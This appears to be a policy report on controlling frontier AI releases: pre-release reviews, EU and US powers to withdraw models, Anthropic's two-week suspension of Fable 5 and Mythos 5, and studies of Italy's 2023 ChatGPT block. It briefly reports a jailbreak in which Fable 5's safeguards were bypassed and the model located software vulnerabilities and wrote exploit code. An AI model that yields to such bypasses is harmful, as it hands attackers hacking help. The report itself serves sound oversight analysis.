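| European Union | Notify the Commission, test the model and reduce systemic risks | No approval needed, but the Commission can punish violations |
| China | Pass a security assessment and register a service for the public | Yes, by withholding registration |
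| California | Publish a report on the model | No |
| New York, from January 2027 | Publish a similar report | No |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that differences over definitions and scope have often held up legislation. For example, California's law starts at 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 counts as risky under the EU's rules but not California's. The NSA measures what a model can do, which is closer to the danger but harder for a developer to predict.

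### How often regulation has delayed releases

The best data on how such rules affect release dates come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the US or not at all. The figure for the UK was 7%.

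The researchers found 68 delays and non-releases. This total seems to count a model twice if it was late in both places, because 11% and 7% of 375 add up to about 68. They attributed 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as too little computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product, which leaves three without a clear cause.

Most of the regulatory cases involved data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video had more trouble than text models. The EU and UK have similar data protection laws, but the EU had more delays. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If so, the EU could have avoided some delays by giving clearer guidance, without weakening privacy.

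The four companies differed a lot in how often they delayed or withheld releases. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. Delays became rarer over time, and there were none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026.

Europeans rarely lacked access to the best AI model. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while that model ranked highest, but European developers could build it into their own software as soon as Americans could.

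GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed releases, which Figueiredo (2026) reported under the headline *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied during only ten months of the study period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them, so it is too early to conclude that the rules don't cause delays.

The causes are less certain than the dates. The researchers used public sources to pick the most likely main reason in each case, and they call the results tentative. Public sources tend to include companies' own explanations, and a company may blame a regulator rather than admit that its product wasn't ready. The report has not gone through formal peer review.

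Euronews (2026) overstated the study's findings when it wrote that data protection rules were "stalling AI adoption" and had left 11% of advanced releases delayed or blocked. The 11% includes delays with other causes, and the researchers counted releases, not how many people or firms adopted AI.

The dataset also measures only delay, so it can't show whether a late release gave a company time to remove personal data or achieved nothing. It is therefore evidence about the drawbacks of regulation but not its benefits. It is also weak evidence about government safety reviews, since most of the delays came from companies' worries about privacy law.

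GovAI suggests that US national security concerns may now limit European access to AI models more than Europe's own regulation does. By 2026, several models, including Mythos Preview, had gone only to selected organisations, and US export controls had led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

### Proposals for a power to block releases

Anthropic has asked for stronger government control than the June order provides. Eight days after Trump signed the order, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported Dario Amodei's view that it should make testing mandatory. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. This would close the gap for models that are dangerous in biology but not in hacking.

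In an essay, Amodei argued that Mythos Preview had shown that AI models have national strategic importance, and that biological risks might soon follow the hacking risks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework published with the essay, proposes that officials be able to "block or deter" a release if the risk of a catastrophe is significant. It also proposes that governments and industry set standards for independent evaluators and ensure they have funding and access. It warns against regulatory power that is too broad or heavy-handed.

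Amodei compares this to the FAA, but the comparison leaves open whether a developer would need the agency's approval to release a model or could release it unless the agency objected. Aircraft must be certified first, and under the same rule a developer would have to wait for approval, however long it took. Giving the agency only a power to block releases would be much easier on developers and would put more pressure on the agency to find problems quickly.

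In November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and controls on the overall pace of development. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, quotes him as wanting "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organisations they license. He also wants to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety.

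Covering training as well as deployment is a substantial change. Neither a release hold nor a power limited to deployment would have stopped the Hugging Face break-in. A power over training might have, if the agency had known that OpenAI's test environment had weak security. But officials would then have to inspect unfinished models and supervise work inside the companies, which takes many more people than checking a finished model.

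*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic and presents the plan as Amodei asking the government to impose his own rules on every frontier developer. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in rules that it already follows and its rivals don't. This is a reason to check the details of its proposal closely, but independent researchers, for example, could support mandatory testing without that interest.

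### Whether reviewers can keep up

Mandatory review would be a heavy load for an agency with a budget of $10 million a year. The four companies in GovAI's dataset made 375 releases in eight years, or about 47 a year. If each release needed a 30-day review, about four models would be under review at any time (47 × 30/365 ≈ 3.9). If reviews took 90 days, about 12 would be. Even with 30-day reviews, an agency that could test only two models at once would finish about 24 a year, so its backlog would grow by more than 20 models a year.

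Many of those releases were minor and would not need a review. But 47 is an average over eight years, and it leaves out every other developer. The calculation mainly shows that a review system needs either a high threshold or a lot more money.

Reviewers need better tests as well as more money. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act. A test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight, for instance, will miss a serious mistake the agent made in the process. A reviewer using such tests could approve a dangerous agent in good faith. Licensed outside evaluators, which Anthropic proposes, would add capacity but would have the same problem.

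### Favouritism and the advantage of large firms

Officials who can refuse a release can use that power to favour some companies over others. They could approve a friendly company's model in a week and keep a critic's waiting for months, and each decision might look reasonable on its own. Approving customers one by one, as with GPT-5.6, gives officials even more ways to do this.

Critics who spoke to the Associated Press worry that the White House could alter or mute the testing centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but a larger budget would be of little use if the centre couldn't report bad results. The US car safety regulator, by comparison, publishes its crash tests, so anyone can see if a popular manufacturer has done badly.

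An AI agency could publish most of its decisions without revealing how to carry out an attack. It could name the model, the type of danger, the dates of the review and whether the developer had to change anything. Fixed deadlines and a right of appeal would also make it harder for the agency to punish a company by delaying its application.

Large companies might gain even from a system that is run honestly, because they can afford lawyers and security-cleared staff, and their lobbyists may help to write the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the big developers had read the White House framework while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A coalition from the left and right has called for the framework to be published. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and is investigating several AI companies,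 has warned them against using safety concerns to lobby for a regulatory "moat" against competitors.

Exempting small companies would be a mistake, because they can also build or publish dangerous models. It would be better to review any model above a capability threshold, help small developers with the cost, and let them find out early whether their model is covered. The June order does let developers find this out early, although they have to know whom to ask.

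A mandatory system would still delay some models that turn out to be harmless. As with a developer's own hold, the public loses more from a fixed wait when progress is faster. According to WPXI, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A fixed wait could also backfire by changing how rivals race.

An example with invented numbers shows when a review is worth the delay. Suppose that delaying a model does society 1 unit of harm, releasing a dangerous one does 200, and a review catches half of the dangerous ones. On average, reviewing a model then prevents 0.5 × 200 = 100 units of harm multiplied by the chance that the model is dangerous. This outweighs the harm from the delay if that chance is above 1%. If reviewers catch only one dangerous model in ten, the chance has to be above 5%. A government that wants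 to review more models without doing more harm than good therefore has to improve its tests first.

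## Suspending a model that is already in use

Release holds and pre-release reviews can only deal with faults found before release. If a fault in a hosted model appears later, the provider can still act, because every request passes through its own computers. It can switch the model off for everyone or take one of several less drastic steps.

### Corrections short of a shutdown

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) describe these options in a framework modelled on how cybersecurity teams respond to break-ins. They give two reasons a provider should expect to need such options. Some dangers appear only when a model meets real users and other software, or after attackers have had time to experiment. Others appear because people find ways to get more out of a model that hasn't changed. In one of their invented cases, a company lets customers send more requests per hour.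 AI agents that used to stall after a few minutes can now work without interruption, and somebody uses them to destabilise a small country's government.

The table lists the main corrections, roughly from least to most disruptive. Some of the preparations in the last column come from O'Brien and colleagues, and others follow from how each correction works.

| Correction | Example | What the provider needs in advance |
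| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking some users | Closing abusers' accounts, or admitting only listed customers | Verified identities, and a list of customers who should keep access |
| Limiting the amount of use | Allowing fewer requests per hour | A usage meter for each account, and exemptions for emergency services and the like |
| Removing features | Turning off web access or fine-tuning | Features it can switch off separately, and a record of who relies on them |
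| Adding filters | Blocking answers that look like malware | Monitoring, and sample requests for measuring false alarms |
| Returning to an older version | Moving all customers to the previous model | Enough computers to run the older model, and tests for the same fault |
| Switching off | Withdrawing the model from everyone | Someone with the authority to do it, fallback models, and contracts that allow it |

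Blocking users works only if the provider knows who they are. It usually knows its paying customers, but people who use the model through a customer's app are harder to identify. If the provider can't tell who the attackers are, it can restrict access to a list of approved customers, such as hospitals. This fails if attackers can take over the approved accounts, which is why the company in another of the invented cases decides to withdraw its model completely.

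Removing a feature can break customers' software. For example, if a provider reduces the amount of text a model can process at once, longer requests stop working. Returning to an older version is simpler for customers, but the older model may have the same fault, so the provider has to test it first.

These corrections also differ in whether they contain a problem or repair it. Closing an account takes minutes and may stop one abuser. Retraining the model or building a better filter can take weeks, and the provider then has to check that the repair hasn't caused new problems. A suspension contains the problem in the meantime, but it can't recover anything the model has already produced, such as a dangerous design that people are sharing.

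Some failures happen too fast for a committee to respond. O'Brien and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. They suggest letting some corrections start automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold. But if the threshold is too low, the provider will interrupt customers unnecessarily, and its staff will start to ignore the alarms. It makes sense to set a low threshold for adding a filter and a high one for a shutdown. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a later report that builds on this framework, adds that a provider needs continuous logging and monitoring to support any of these corrections.

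The provider also has to decide who may switch the model off. In a third hypothetical case, a model begins to misbehave at one in the morning. By five, the security team has concluded that there has been a hack but doesn't yet know the cause. The company's plan allows the team to shut the model down without waking the chief executive, so it does. Without such a plan, the team would have to wake someone up and argue about lost revenue first.

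Contracts can also give a provider a financial reason to bring back a dangerous model too early, for example if they guarantee that its service will be available 99.9% of the time. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that these contracts make exceptions for safety measures. They would also require partner companies that hold a copy of the weights to make the same corrections as the developer. Otherwise, customers could still reach the model through a partner after the developer had withdrawn it.

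### What the European Commission can order

A government may want a model corrected when its provider doesn't. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand corrections to general-purpose models on the European market. *Article 93* of the AI Act lets it ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The Act defines the last two terms for AI systems. Withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching more customers, while a recall takes it back from those who have it or disables it. For a hosted model, a provider could do both by blocking European users. If the weights are public, the provider can stop offering them but can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

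The Commission can demand that a provider reduce a risk only if an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk at EU level. Oddly, the article sets no such condition for a recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would probably need a serious reason anyway, since EU law requires its measures to be proportionate.

The Commission's AI Office can first hold talks with the provider. If the provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often settle by changing their behaviour. Such a settlement could lead to one of the milder corrections, such as a new filter, without a recall.

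Although Article 93 uses the word "request", the European Commission's *Article 101* applies the Act's fines to providers that ignore a requested measure. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, which Christoph puts at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The provider must have a chance to respond before the Commission fines it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

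This procedure may be too slow in an emergency, so in July the Commission gave itself a faster option in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, it can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market, so the Commission can also block a release in advance. But it must first make a preliminary finding that the provider broke the Act, so it may be unable to use this power against a dangerous model whose provider followed every rule.

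A provider facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. The provision on interim measures sets no such period, which is understandable in an emergency but gives the provider less protection against a mistake.

The Commission has started using its milder powers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal questions to providers on August 24. On September 11, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. The Commission does not appear to have ordered a recall so far.

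The EU may find it hard to judge when a recall is justified. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A small unit can read a provider's documents, but it would struggle to test several frontier models during a crisis.

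### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The best-documented suspension so far took place in the United States. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, along with Mythos 5 for selected partners. In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on Fable 5's safeguards. Its own testers, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours trying to get past those safeguards.

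On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. The rule also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export.

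CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. US citizens could legally have kept using both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

Anthropic could have blocked users by location, as OpenAI did in Italy in 2023, but this would not have satisfied the order. It would have let in a French engineer in California and blocked an American on holiday in Paris. Anthropic could also have asked users to state their nationality, but some would have lied, and the company faced criminal penalties. It had never collected the information it needed to restrict only some users, so it shut the model down for everyone.

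Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for affected companies, calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It also explains that the order was hard to apply to business customers because an American company may employ foreign engineers, or its software may automatically send their requests to Fable 5. Even if Anthropic had verified which companies were American, those companies would still have had to check their own staff.

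### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick's letter cited laws that let the government control exports of civilian technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence purposes, but it did not explain the danger. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration later said it feared hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, meaning bypass their safeguards. Anthropic traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and produced code showing how to exploit one.

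Officials may have first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market. If those requests came before the order, Anthropic had more warning than the timing of the letter suggests.

Anthropic said it would comply but called the order a mistake in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day. It said it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that no company can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so withdrawing models over such a narrow one would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry.

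Anthropic later tested this objection in more detail. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report. Eight models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code that exploited one of these vulnerabilities.

If these results are right, the reported behaviour gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. A foreign intelligence service that lost access to Fable 5 could have used Kimi K2.7 for the same task. The tests are Anthropic's own, but the company says the Commerce Department's testing centre examined Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

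But the objection is weaker when judged by what officials could have known on June 12. They had a report that someone had bypassed the safeguards on a model that, without them, was better at hacking than any other on general sale. The examples in the report were harmless, but the same method might have worked on more harmful requests. Experts need time to find out what a jailbreak makes possible, and a short suspension could be reasonable while they do. Officials could have said this in the letter and set a date for reviewing the order.

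The reason for including Mythos 5 in the order is less clear. Anthropic had lifted the relevant safeguards on that model for vetted partners, so a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards gave those partners nothing new. The government may have worried about any foreign access to the underlying model, but it has not published a technical explanation.

### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on the Monday after the order. On June 26, two weeks after the shutdown, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for over 100 US companies and federal agencies. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out* cites a letter in which Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for these "trusted partners". Limiting access to a list of approved users is one of the milder corrections. Foreign partners in Project Glasswing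 had to wait longer.

The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait until Anthropic could restore access there.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The figure covers only that technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would resist a different one. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

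*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also promised the government it would look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity. The company also promised officials early access to future models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security.

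Anthropic could probably have added the new classifier while Fable 5 was still running, as providers often update filters on live services. The two-week shutdown while it built the classifier made little difference to safety if the jailbreak was as minor as the company's tests suggest, but was valuable if the jailbreak could have exposed Fable 5's full hacking skills. Sending all security-related requests to Opus 4.8 in the meantime would have kept Fable 5 available for other uses, but the order did not allow this.

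Neither side had an agreed way to tell a minor jailbreak from a serious one. After the suspension, Anthropic and several partners began drafting a scale with four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much work an attacker needs to make use of it;
- how easily others can find it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first. A scale like this would be most useful if it matched each score to the correction it justifies, and if the government accepted it before the next case. Almost three years earlier, O'Brien and colleagues had recommended setting such thresholds in advance.

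### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 compared

The government asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was still suspended, so two leading models were under different kinds of control in the same month.

| | Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Staggered release of GPT-5.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | The order took effect at once, on a Friday evening | OpenAI received the request before general release |
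| Who lost what | All users lost a model they already had | Customers outside the preview waited for a new model and kept the old ones |
| Duration | 19 days for Fable 5; 14 days for the first Mythos 5 users to regain access | 15 days from Altman's message to staff until general release |
| Legal basis | Export-control law, with penalties | An informal request |
| What changed before access opened | A new classifier and promises to the government | Neither side has published any changes |

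The staggered release disrupted customers much less than the suspension did, since few could have built anything that depended on GPT-5.6. The suspension had a firmer legal basis and led to a documented change in the safeguards, though that change may not have required a suspension.

Two cases, one staggered release and one suspension, can't show which measure prevents harm better. Nobody has reported a major attack that either measure stopped or failed to stop, but that would be likely even if one measure were much worse than the other. If a serious attack had a 5% chance of happening during a staggered release and a 20% chance during a suspension, for example, the chance of seeing no attack in either case would be 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%.

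The cases also differed in other ways that make them hard to compare. Officials had a specific report about Fable 5, but have not described a comparable one about GPT-5.6. Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad, because the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year after a dispute over military uses of its models. The suspension may also be part of the reason OpenAI was willing to accept a delay, so the cases may not be independent.

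### The case for suspension

Customers lose less from a delayed release than from a suspension, which is a reason to prefer delay. But a developer that delays a release has to predict what millions of people will do with the model from test results and perhaps a few weeks of limited use. If the prediction is too pessimistic, people wait unnecessarily. A provider that waits until something goes wrong can act on evidence and suspend only the models that turn out to have a serious fault.

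Suspending only the models that prove faulty can cause less loss overall than holding back every model, even though each suspension is more disruptive. Suppose that holding a model back causes society a loss of 1 unit, suspending it after release causes a loss of 10, and one model in 20 has a fault serious enough to require suspension. Holding back every model then causes a loss of 1 unit per model, while relying on suspensions causes an average loss of 0.5 units per model, plus the harm done before the provider acts.

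A hold that finds every fault is worthwhile if a faulty model would do more than 10 units of harm before suspension. If the hold finds only half of the faults, the harm has to exceed 30 units, because the provider still has to suspend the other faulty models later. Poor pre-release tests therefore strengthen the case for suspension. But if a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the harm before suspension could be far greater than 30 units, and even a mediocre test would justify delaying release.

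In the Fable 5 case, officials acted on a prediction about what hostile users might do, so it is a poor example of acting on observed harm. Anthropic said nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result, and the government has not publicly described one. Officials would have relied on the same kind of prediction before release, when acting would have caused much less disruption.

The case shows that a fault can appear even after extensive testing. Thousands of hours of attacks on the safeguards had not prevented the Amazon report, which reached the government within three days of launch. A longer delay might have helped if Anthropic had used it to let more outside researchers test the safeguards. Amazon was already a partner in Project Glasswing and could perhaps have found the problem then. But the company can't invite everyone who will eventually attack a model, and some attacks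 depend on tools that don't exist yet. No delay of ordinary length would have revealed the problem in one of O'Brien's cases, where people use a leaked model to break the safeguards of a better one that has been on sale for six months.

Once such a fault appears, the provider has to correct or suspend the model already in use, because delaying the next version does not affect the current one.

Suspension works only if the provider notices the fault and is willing to act. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days in 2022. O'Brien and colleagues observe that few customers depended on either, and worry that companies will be more reluctant to withdraw a model that is part of many other products. A model can now become widely used very quickly. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 three days after its release,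 and described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

A provider that trusts its off switch may also test less carefully before release, especially if competitors are about to launch. O'Brien and colleagues warn against this and consider prevention the better protection. The off switch also becomes less useful the longer a model is in use, unless the provider has rehearsed the milder corrections and its most important customers know which fallback model they would use.

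## What delays and suspensions cost the people who depend on a model

During a delay, users keep their current version but go without the new one's improvements. If their current version is suspended, they have to do the work of switching to a fallback model, and they lose whatever the suspended version did better.

Suppose a team saves 10 hours of work a week with its current model. It would save 12 hours with the new version and 9 with the fallback. Switching to the fallback takes 15 hours, because the team has to rewrite its instructions to the model, test the results and repair whatever stopped working. With these invented numbers, three weeks of each would cost:

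| What happens for three weeks | Loss per week | Switching | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The provider delays the new version | 2 hours | None | 6 hours |
| The provider suspends the current version, and the team uses the fallback | 1 hour | 15 hours | 18 hours |
| The provider suspends the current version, and there is no fallback | 10 hours | None | 30 hours |

The team loses the least time in the delay, of the three cases, but the loss grows the longer the delay lasts. After nine weeks the team has lost 18 hours, as many as in the three-week suspension with a fallback.

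Switching takes most of the 18 hours, so if the team switches straight away, it loses almost as much time to a short suspension as to a long one. Waiting without a model loses the team 10 hours a week, so it is the better choice if the suspension lasts less than about 12 days. But the team usually has to choose without knowing how long the suspension will last.

A team that had already tested the fallback might switch in three hours and lose six hours in total, the same as with the delay. The testing also takes time, but the team can do it in a quiet week.

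Hours saved are only a rough measure of what a model is worth. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) surveyed people about how much time AI saved them and how their output had changed. It found almost no correlation between the two (0.008), and 36% of users said their output had fallen. A team that loses 18 hours of savings may therefore produce no less, but it may lose free time or time it had spent doing the work better, which also matters to its members. These figures are based on respondents' own estimates, and according to the paper, output should rise as people get used to the tools.

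### Italy's ChatGPT order

Much of the evidence on what people lose in a suspension comes from ChatGPT's suspension in Italy in the spring of 2023. According to *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI discovered a security flaw on March 20 that had let some ChatGPT users see other people's chats and personal information. Ten days later, the Italian data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, with a possible fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide sales. OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses on March 31 and reopened the service on April 28, after adding age checks and a way for users to object to the use of their data for training.

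The order is useful to researchers because few people expected it and it affected only one country. They can compare the change in Italy with the change elsewhere over the same days, a method called difference-in-differences. If output falls by 5% in Italy and by 1% in France, for example, they attribute the difference of four percentage points to the order.

While ChatGPT was blocked in Italy, programmers there could still use GitHub Copilot, a code-completion assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology. They could also reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location. The studies therefore measure the effects of losing one popular tool that people could partly replace or get back.

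### Three studies of programmers

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days.

This figure covers only the roughly 4,600 users who listed an employer or another organisation, and only "releases", which are finished versions of software that other people can download. The chance that one of these users published a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%. Given the paper's margin of error, the true fall could have been anywhere from about 10% to 90% of that average. Broader measures of activity showed no significant change, nor did any measure for users without an organisation. The effect on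 releases had disappeared by the third working day.

The two economists replaced this paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and covered four working days on each side of the block. They found no significant change in overall output, except that Italians became about a third less likely to close an "issue" (a reported bug or request) on a given day.

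Surprisingly, less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. Among users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, the chance of doing any productive work on a given day rose by about two percentage points, from an average of 23%. Project owners also accepted more of the changes these users proposed.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down. They cite a test in which it answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also suggest that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction. Either way, a finding about beginners using an error-prone chatbot in 2023 is weak evidence of what beginners would lose in a suspension today.

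Experienced programmers may have become less productive. When the researchers compared people working on the same project, experienced Italians fell behind their foreign colleagues on one of three measures of output. They also closed fewer issues.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy blocked ChatGPT until four weeks after the four-week block ended. They measured output by counting new projects, saved changes to code and proposals to merge changes, and found that losing ChatGPT reduced it by 6.4%. Users also took up new programming languages 8.4% less. When access returned, they reviewed and discussed each other's work 9.6% more.

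In this study, it was the less experienced programmers who lost the most output.

| Study | Countries compared with Italy | Period | Overall result | Less experienced users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 version | Austria, France | Two working days on each side, then three more | Fewer releases for two days, among users with an organisation | Unclear |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days on each side | No significant change, except fewer issues closed | Output rose |
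| Bonabi and colleagues | France, Portugal | Sixteen weeks | Output fell by 6.4% | Output fell most |

Both results for beginners could be right. A beginner may get more done in the first few days without a tool that makes mistakes, then get stuck on a harder problem in the third week. In the 2024 paper, beginners' gains peaked two days after the block and then shrank, which fits this explanation. But the studies also used different control countries and measures of output, so the disagreement may be unrelated to timing.

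Of these figures, 6.4% is the best estimate of what programmers lost during a month-long suspension in 2023, because it covers the whole month. It is an average over all the users in the study, including any who had never used ChatGPT, so those who relied on it probably lost more.

### Getting round the block

Many Italians looked for ways around Italy's block on ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that Google searches about VPNs jumped on the first working day of the block and returned to normal over the next three days. Use of Tor bridges, which are hard-to-block entry points to a network that hides users' locations, was about 9% higher over the week.

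The economists first thought that the time people spent on these workarounds explained the fall in releases. This is less convincing now that the larger study has found no general fall in output. But the workarounds do affect who loses access during a suspension. According to the 2024 paper, many employers prohibit VPNs and Tor on work computers. An office worker who followed the rules lost the tool for a month, while someone determined to use it at home could probably get it back the same evening. Would-be attackers belong to the second group, so a location-based block may hinder honest users more than the people it is most important to stop.

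### Companies and investors

Bertomeu and colleagues compared 228 listed Italian companies with 228 similar ones elsewhere in Europe to see whether investors marked down companies whose work generative AI could do or speed up, mainly those in information and professional services. During the block, shares of these exposed Italian companies did about 9% worse than the comparison predicted. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant reaction.

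Part of the 9% comes from other European countries, where exposed companies did 4.7% better than other companies. The rest comes from Italy, where exposed companies did about 4% worse than others.

The fall in share prices was also far too large to reflect only a month's lost work. If a company worth 15 times its annual profit lost an entire month's profit, its value should fall by only about 0.6%. The shares had not recovered two months after ChatGPT returned, and the researchers suggest that investors had become worried about future regulation. If so, a suspension can hurt companies even after the provider restores access, by making investors expect another one.

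Small companies did about 7% worse than large ones, and young companies did about 7% worse than old ones. Small and young companies may have relied more on a cheap tool to compete with bigger rivals. As with the main result, these gaps could also reflect what investors feared would come next.

The same researchers have stronger evidence on financial analysts, because they could compare analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who followed the same company, and the company's own troubles would affect both groups. During the block, the analysts in Italy became about 11% less likely to publish a forecast. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version, also reports that forecasts became less accurate. Tools for detecting AI-written text indicated that the analysts in Italy had used less AI, and the effects were larger for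 those whose earlier reports looked most AI-written. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version no longer mentions the 9%.

### Outages and four days without AI

Accidental outages also show how much people rely on a model. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that fewer shares changed hands in the United States while ChatGPT was down. The researchers studied eight outages between February and August 2023, which lasted from 18 minutes to four hours, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*. Chong puts the fall at roughly 10% of average trading volume, but another article from SMU, the Singapore university where the researchers work, puts it at roughly 6%.

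Trading took about half an hour to fall, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to make sense of news rather than to place orders. The fall was larger for companies that had just published news. This is good evidence that investors relied on ChatGPT, but it is hard to estimate their losses from the drop in trading, because an investor who waits two hours may be no worse off.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea, most of them students, to work without any language model for four days and keep a diary. In the worked example's terms, this is a suspension with no fallback.

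The participants put off some tasks and dropped others. They sent emails in rougher English, spent longer searching for information and sometimes worked overtime. One junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Several avoided asking colleagues for help because they didn't want to be a nuisance, although some who did ask found people more helpful than the models.

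They also found some benefits. People understood their work better when they had to reason through it themselves, and felt more strongly that the result was theirs. They thought harder about which tasks were worth doing. Counting only the hours lost may therefore slightly overstate the harm of a suspension, at least for people who are still learning their job.

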